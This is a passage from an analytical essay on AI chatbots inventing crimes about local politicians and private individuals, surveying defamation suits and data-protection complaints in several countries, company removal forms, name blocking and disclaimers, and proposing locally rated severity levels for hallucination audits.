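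Some evidence suggests that people act on such claims, but it comes from plaintiffs. Wolf River Electric, a solar company in Minnesota, says it lost customers after an AI system wrongly reported that the state's attorney general was suing it, according to the law firm Haynes Boone (2026). Starbuck says two people approached him about things Google's AI had told them. No court has tested either account.

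A local figure may also never find out about false statements. Unlike a newspaper story, which is the same for every reader, a chatbot's answer appears on one person's screen and may differ the next time, as with the scandals Bing Chat invented about Swiss politicians. If the deputy checks chatbots' answers about herself, she will probably ask in Portuguese. A foreign journalist or a charity considering a grant for her rural wells might ask in English and get a different answer. Earlier experiments support the claim that answers vary with language. It is plausible that politicians fail to notice false statements, but this is only an inference.

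### Who has complained, and with what result

Brian Hood is probably the deputy's closest anglophone counterpart among people who have taken action. In 2023, when he was mayor of Hepburn Shire in Victoria, Australia, he objected to ChatGPT's claim that he had gone to prison over a bribery scandal in which he was actually the whistleblower. His lawyers gave OpenAI 28 days to correct the claim. He had abandoned the case by February 2024, mainly because of the cost, according to a Canberra Times report cited in *AI說你犯罪怎麼辦？* (yam News, 2026), an article by a reputation-management business.

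Mark Walters, a radio host in the United States, took his case further, but a Georgia court ruled for OpenAI in May 2025. A journalist had asked ChatGPT to summarise a lawsuit, and it replied that the suit accused Walters of embezzling money from a gun-rights group. According to yam News's summary of the judgment, the journalist hadn't believed the answer, a reasonable reader in his position wouldn't have taken it as fact, and Walters had proved neither negligence nor harm. The journalist could check the answer against the lawsuit, but a voter asking about the deputy would often have nothing to check it against. The court's reasoning might therefore help OpenAI less in the deputy's case, though she would have to find such a voter.

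Starbuck's suit against Google is continuing after Adams refused to dismiss it on 24 July 2026. The ruling only allows Starbuck to try to prove his allegations, which it treated as true, as courts do at this stage. Some of them look weak. To show that other people had read the false statements, Starbuck relied partly on output from Google's AI stating that it had given false information about him to 2,843,917 users. Adams held only that this number was possible, and it may itself be a fabrication, since chatbots don't normally have access to such records.

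In another American suit at a similar stage, James Keene, a former FBI operative whose story became the television series *Black Bird*, alleges that Google's AI Overviews, the summaries that appear with its search results, described him as serving a life sentence for murdering three women. He says that one summary cited Wikipedia for the life sentence, although the Wikipedia article contained no such claim. According to Bot Mutiny's *Keene Amends Defamation Suit Against Google* (2026), a judge let part of the case proceed in September 2026, and Keene filed an amended complaint on 14 October. In it, he alleges that the false claims continued long after he had told Google about them.

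German courts have given claimants faster results. On 28 May 2026, a regional court in Munich issued an interim injunction over Google's AI Overviews that linked two publishers to fraud. Vetrugno points out in *Who Speaks When the Algorithm Speaks?* (2026) that the falsehood was ordinary but the court's theory of liability was new. According to The Decoder's *Landmark German ruling declares Google's AI Overviews are Google's own words* (2026), the court treated the summaries as Google's own content. PPC Land explains that for two decades, German courts had held search engines liable only after someone notified them of an obvious infringement.

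The Decoder reports that a Berlin court took the older view in early June, though in a different context. Google announced an appeal against the Munich ruling but then settled, so no higher court has resolved the disagreement.

A court in Aachen followed Munich in September, in a case much closer to the deputy's. A professor of neuroradiology left his post as head of a hospital department in June 2026. In August he found that Google's AI attributed his departure to a sexual assault on a secretary. When he searched for his name with words such as "suspension", it produced long accounts of the legal proceedings, with an invented timeline. The court's own records showed that the criminal case was against a different former professor, so the answers combined mistaken identity with fabricated details.

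Google refused to remove the material after the professor sent a detailed warning, according to Pixel Magazine's *Tribunais alemães dizem que respostas de IA do Google são da Google* (2026). Because of that warning, he might have won under the older rule too. The injunction of 24 September isn't final.

In March 2025, the Austrian privacy group noyb complained to the Norwegian data protection authority on behalf of Arve Hjalmar Holmen, a Norwegian (noyb, 2025). Holmen had asked ChatGPT who he was, and it answered that he had murdered two of his sons, tried to murder the third and received a 21-year sentence. It got the number and sex of his children and the name of his home town right (Euronews, 2025), which would have made the false story more convincing to anyone who knew him slightly. Holmen is a private individual rather than a local public figure, but as with the deputy, there was little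 public text about him for a model to learn from. The Irish authority took over as lead regulator, and noyb still listed the case as pending 20 months after the complaint.

Martin Bernklau, a German journalist who covered trials for decades, discovered in 2024 that Microsoft's Copilot presented him as having committed crimes he had reported on. heise online's *ChatGPT turns man into murderer* seems to describe the same case, though it doesn't name him and identifies the chatbot as ChatGPT. According to the article, the system mixed up the reporter with his stories. This could happen to any local journalist whose name appears mainly above articles about other people's misdeeds.

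Chinese courts have also ruled against developers. A court ordered an apology after Baidu's AI generated a false claim that a lawyer had received a prison sentence, according to OECD's *Chinese Courts Rule Against AI Platforms for Defamation and Copyright Infringement* (2026). MLex's *Nanjing appeal court holds China AI provider liable for hallucinated defamation* (2026) reports that an appeal court held a provider responsible for false information about an individual, but did not make providers liable regardless of fault.

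In a prominent dispute in Brazil, the electoral court asked Google for an explanation in October 2026 after a complaint that Gemini and the AI Mode of Google's search engine had attributed false statements to President Lula (Fraga, 2026, *TSE cobra explicações do Google após IA atribuir falas falsas a Lula*). Lula is the country's best-documented politician, and a state deputy with the same complaint would be less likely to make the national news.

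These cases are poor evidence of where models fabricate most, because lawsuits mostly arise where people know about a false statement, can afford a lawyer and have a court that will hear them. Models could invent ten times as many crimes about politicians in Bihar or western Kenya as about Americans without changing where lawsuits are filed. Starbuck, for example, lives in Tennessee but sued in Delaware, where Google is registered and a complaint needs to show only that success is possible. Claims Journal's *Google Ordered to Defend Conservative Activist Starbuck's AI Defamation Suit* (2026) calls Delaware a go-to venue for politically charged defamation cases, and notes that the president of France is suing an American podcaster there.

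### Suing for defamation

A foreign politician could in principle sue an American company in the United States. According to the Hoover Institution's *Can AI Libel You?* (2026), a discussion with the law professor Eugene Volokh, Section 230 protects websites from liability for what their users post but doesn't cover text that an AI system writes itself. But a public figure must prove "actual malice" by clear and convincing evidence. This means showing that the people at the company who were responsible for the publication knew the statement was false or recklessly disregarded whether it was. An elected deputy would very probably have to meet this standard.

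Starbuck's approach suggests how she might try. He wrote to Google's legal department on 31 July and 12 August 2025, and all 22 of the statements he is suing over came later. If she sends a dated notice and then records the same claim again, the company can't easily say it couldn't have known. She would need to have seen the claim, though, and to have the money for a case that could take years. Cost stopped Hood, even though he was a mayor in a rich country with English-speaking lawyers.

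Suing at home is cheaper, but it works best in a country that matters to the company. The website of Brazil's electoral courts, the Justiça Eleitoral, carries Google's plan for complying with the rules on the 2026 election. The plan covers Gemini and the AI features in Google's search engine. A judge in a small country may have little influence over a company that has no office or bank account there.

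The German disagreement matters a great deal to people who find out late. A company that is liable only after a warning owes nothing for the months when nobody noticed, whereas it can be liable from the start if the answers are its own statements. The Munich order also carries fines of up to €250,000 per violation. The Aachen injunction, however, prohibits three particular versions of the story. A model that words its answers differently each time could produce a fourth, and the professor might then have to argue about whether the order covers it.

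For someone far from Delaware or Munich, the most practical defendant may be whoever repeats the claim. A Beijing court held that people who publish AI-written text are responsible for checking it, according to MLex's *Beijing court rejects AI defense in defamation case*. If other countries' courts agree, the deputy could go to an ordinary local court and sue, in Portuguese, a local blogger who posted the school-meals story, but the chatbot could still repeat the story to other users.

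### Demanding accurate data

European data protection law requires organisations to keep personal data accurate. noyb argues that ChatGPT's false statements about Holmen broke this rule, and wants the regulator to order OpenAI to delete the output and adjust the model. This route has advantages for a local figure. The regulator pays for the investigation, the complainant doesn't need to show who read the statement, and the penalty can reach 4% of a company's worldwide annual turnover, as the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre notes.

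It is also slow, as Holmen's case shows, and correcting a model is technically awkward. According to heise online, OpenAI said in an earlier case about a wrong date of birth that it couldn't correct the data and could only block certain prompts.

ChatGPT no longer gives the murder story when someone asks about Holmen, which noyb attributes to its use of web search. Web search helps people who have a reliable page for it to find. It may help the deputy less because she is hard to search for, and ChatGPT may still produce the original false statement when search is off.

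As in Europe, data protection laws in Brazil and Kenya include a duty of accuracy. Whether a local politician can use these laws depends on the regulator having enough staff to pursue a foreign company and on the company cooperating.

### Forms, blocked names and warnings

The simplest remedy is to ask the company. According to yam News, anyone can use OpenAI's privacy portal, with or without an account, to request the removal of personal data from ChatGPT's answers. They have to explain what is inaccurate and may have to prove their identity. OpenAI decides case by case, and its decision affects only ChatGPT. Google lets people report an AI Overview through the "dislike" button below it.

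These forms are free and, at least in principle, open to people in small countries. But each complaint deals with only one answer from one company, while the deputy has a different problem with every chatbot. A reviewer in another country also has to use records in Portuguese to judge whether prosecutors charged a Brazilian politician in 2019. The Aachen professor sent a detailed complaint about a case in a German court and still got a refusal. Nobody can correct every copy of an openly available model that thousands of people have downloaded.

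Blocking a name is more drastic. After Hood's complaint, OpenAI corrected what newer versions of ChatGPT said about him, while an older version showed an error message when users asked about him. A block reliably prevents new accusations under that name, including ones the victim would never have discovered. This could be a good solution for a private person like Holmen.

Blocking a politician's name is usually a bad solution. Voters would lose true information too, and a deputy with a real criminal conviction could ask for a block to hide it. Blocking by name is also imprecise. A block on "Reis" would affect a great many Brazilians, and a block on the deputy's legal name would miss her ballot name. A politician in Bihar might need blocks in Devanagari and in every common Latin spelling.

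Warnings such as "AI can make mistakes" have protected companies more than the people their chatbots describe. OpenAI's warnings counted in its favour against Walters. Warnings also helped a Chinese developer whose chatbot gave a student wrong information about a university campus and promised him 100,000 yuan if it proved wrong. According to Cai's *Navigating the ghosts in the machine*, the Hangzhou Internet Court found no actual harm and, partly because of the warnings, no fault. CTILS's *Chinese AI Service Provider Found Not Liable for Generating AI “Hallucinations”* (2026) adds that the developer had used the accuracy safeguards common in the industry. Neither side appealed, according to Liang of the law firm Gowling WLG. The ruling may not extend to defamation, because an invented crime is a much more serious error than a wrong address.

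The Munich court, by contrast, rejected Google's argument that users should check the results themselves. Adams left the question open because she had no evidence of what the warnings said or who saw them. noyb argues that a company can't spread falsehoods and then add a small notice that they may be untrue.

A general warning to check a chatbot's answers is least useful for local figures. Claims about a senator are easy to check, but claims about a state deputy may be impossible to check. The warning also appears on every answer, so it doesn't help readers distinguish a well-supported biography of a president from a guess about a deputy. A notice that the chatbot had found only one short page about the deputy would be more useful to voters. Declining to answer questions about crimes when the chatbot has no source would protect the deputy better than either the warning or the notice.

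### Letting local readers set the levels

For tests, the first consequence is that false statements at levels 3 and 4 need their own line in the results, with the number of people they concern. They will usually be rare, so the samples have to be large. If a researcher finds none in 300 independent answers, the true rate could still be as high as about 1%:

upper limit ≈ 3 ÷ number of answers

Comparing groups is even harder. If the true rates were 1% for Brazilian deputies and 0.5% for Ohio representatives, a study would need about 4,700 independent answers per group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. A small audit that finds two invented scandals about Brazilians and one about Americans provides almost no evidence of a gap, though all three may need urgent correction.

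It also follows that researchers in California or London shouldn't set the levels alone. A false claim that a legislator has changed party would hardly surprise anyone in São Paulo, where legislators often switch, but it could end a career in Ohio. A false statement about a politician's religion, caste or ethnic loyalties may look like level 0 in translation but put her in physical danger at home.

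Legal vocabulary causes similar trouble. In Brazil, an *indiciado* is someone the police have formally named as a suspect, a *denunciado* is someone prosecutors have charged, and a *réu* is a defendant in a case that a judge has accepted. All three are level 3, but an English-speaking grader could easily think one of them means "convicted".

Researchers could write roughly 50 false statements covering the whole range and have a panel in each place rate them before seeing any chatbot's answers. The panels should include journalists, ordinary voters, and people who have been targets of false accusations, particularly women and members of minorities. If panel members disagree sharply about a statement, researchers should publish the disagreement, because an average of 2 could mean that half the panel thought the statement harmless and half thought it disastrous.

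Local ratings make countries hard to compare, since more level 4 claims in one country might only mean that its panel was stricter. Researchers can address this by also sorting claims into the same categories everywhere, such as convictions, charges and party switches. They can then compare invented convictions in Brazil directly with those in Ohio, and use the local levels to see which other falsehoods people in each place would want fixed first.
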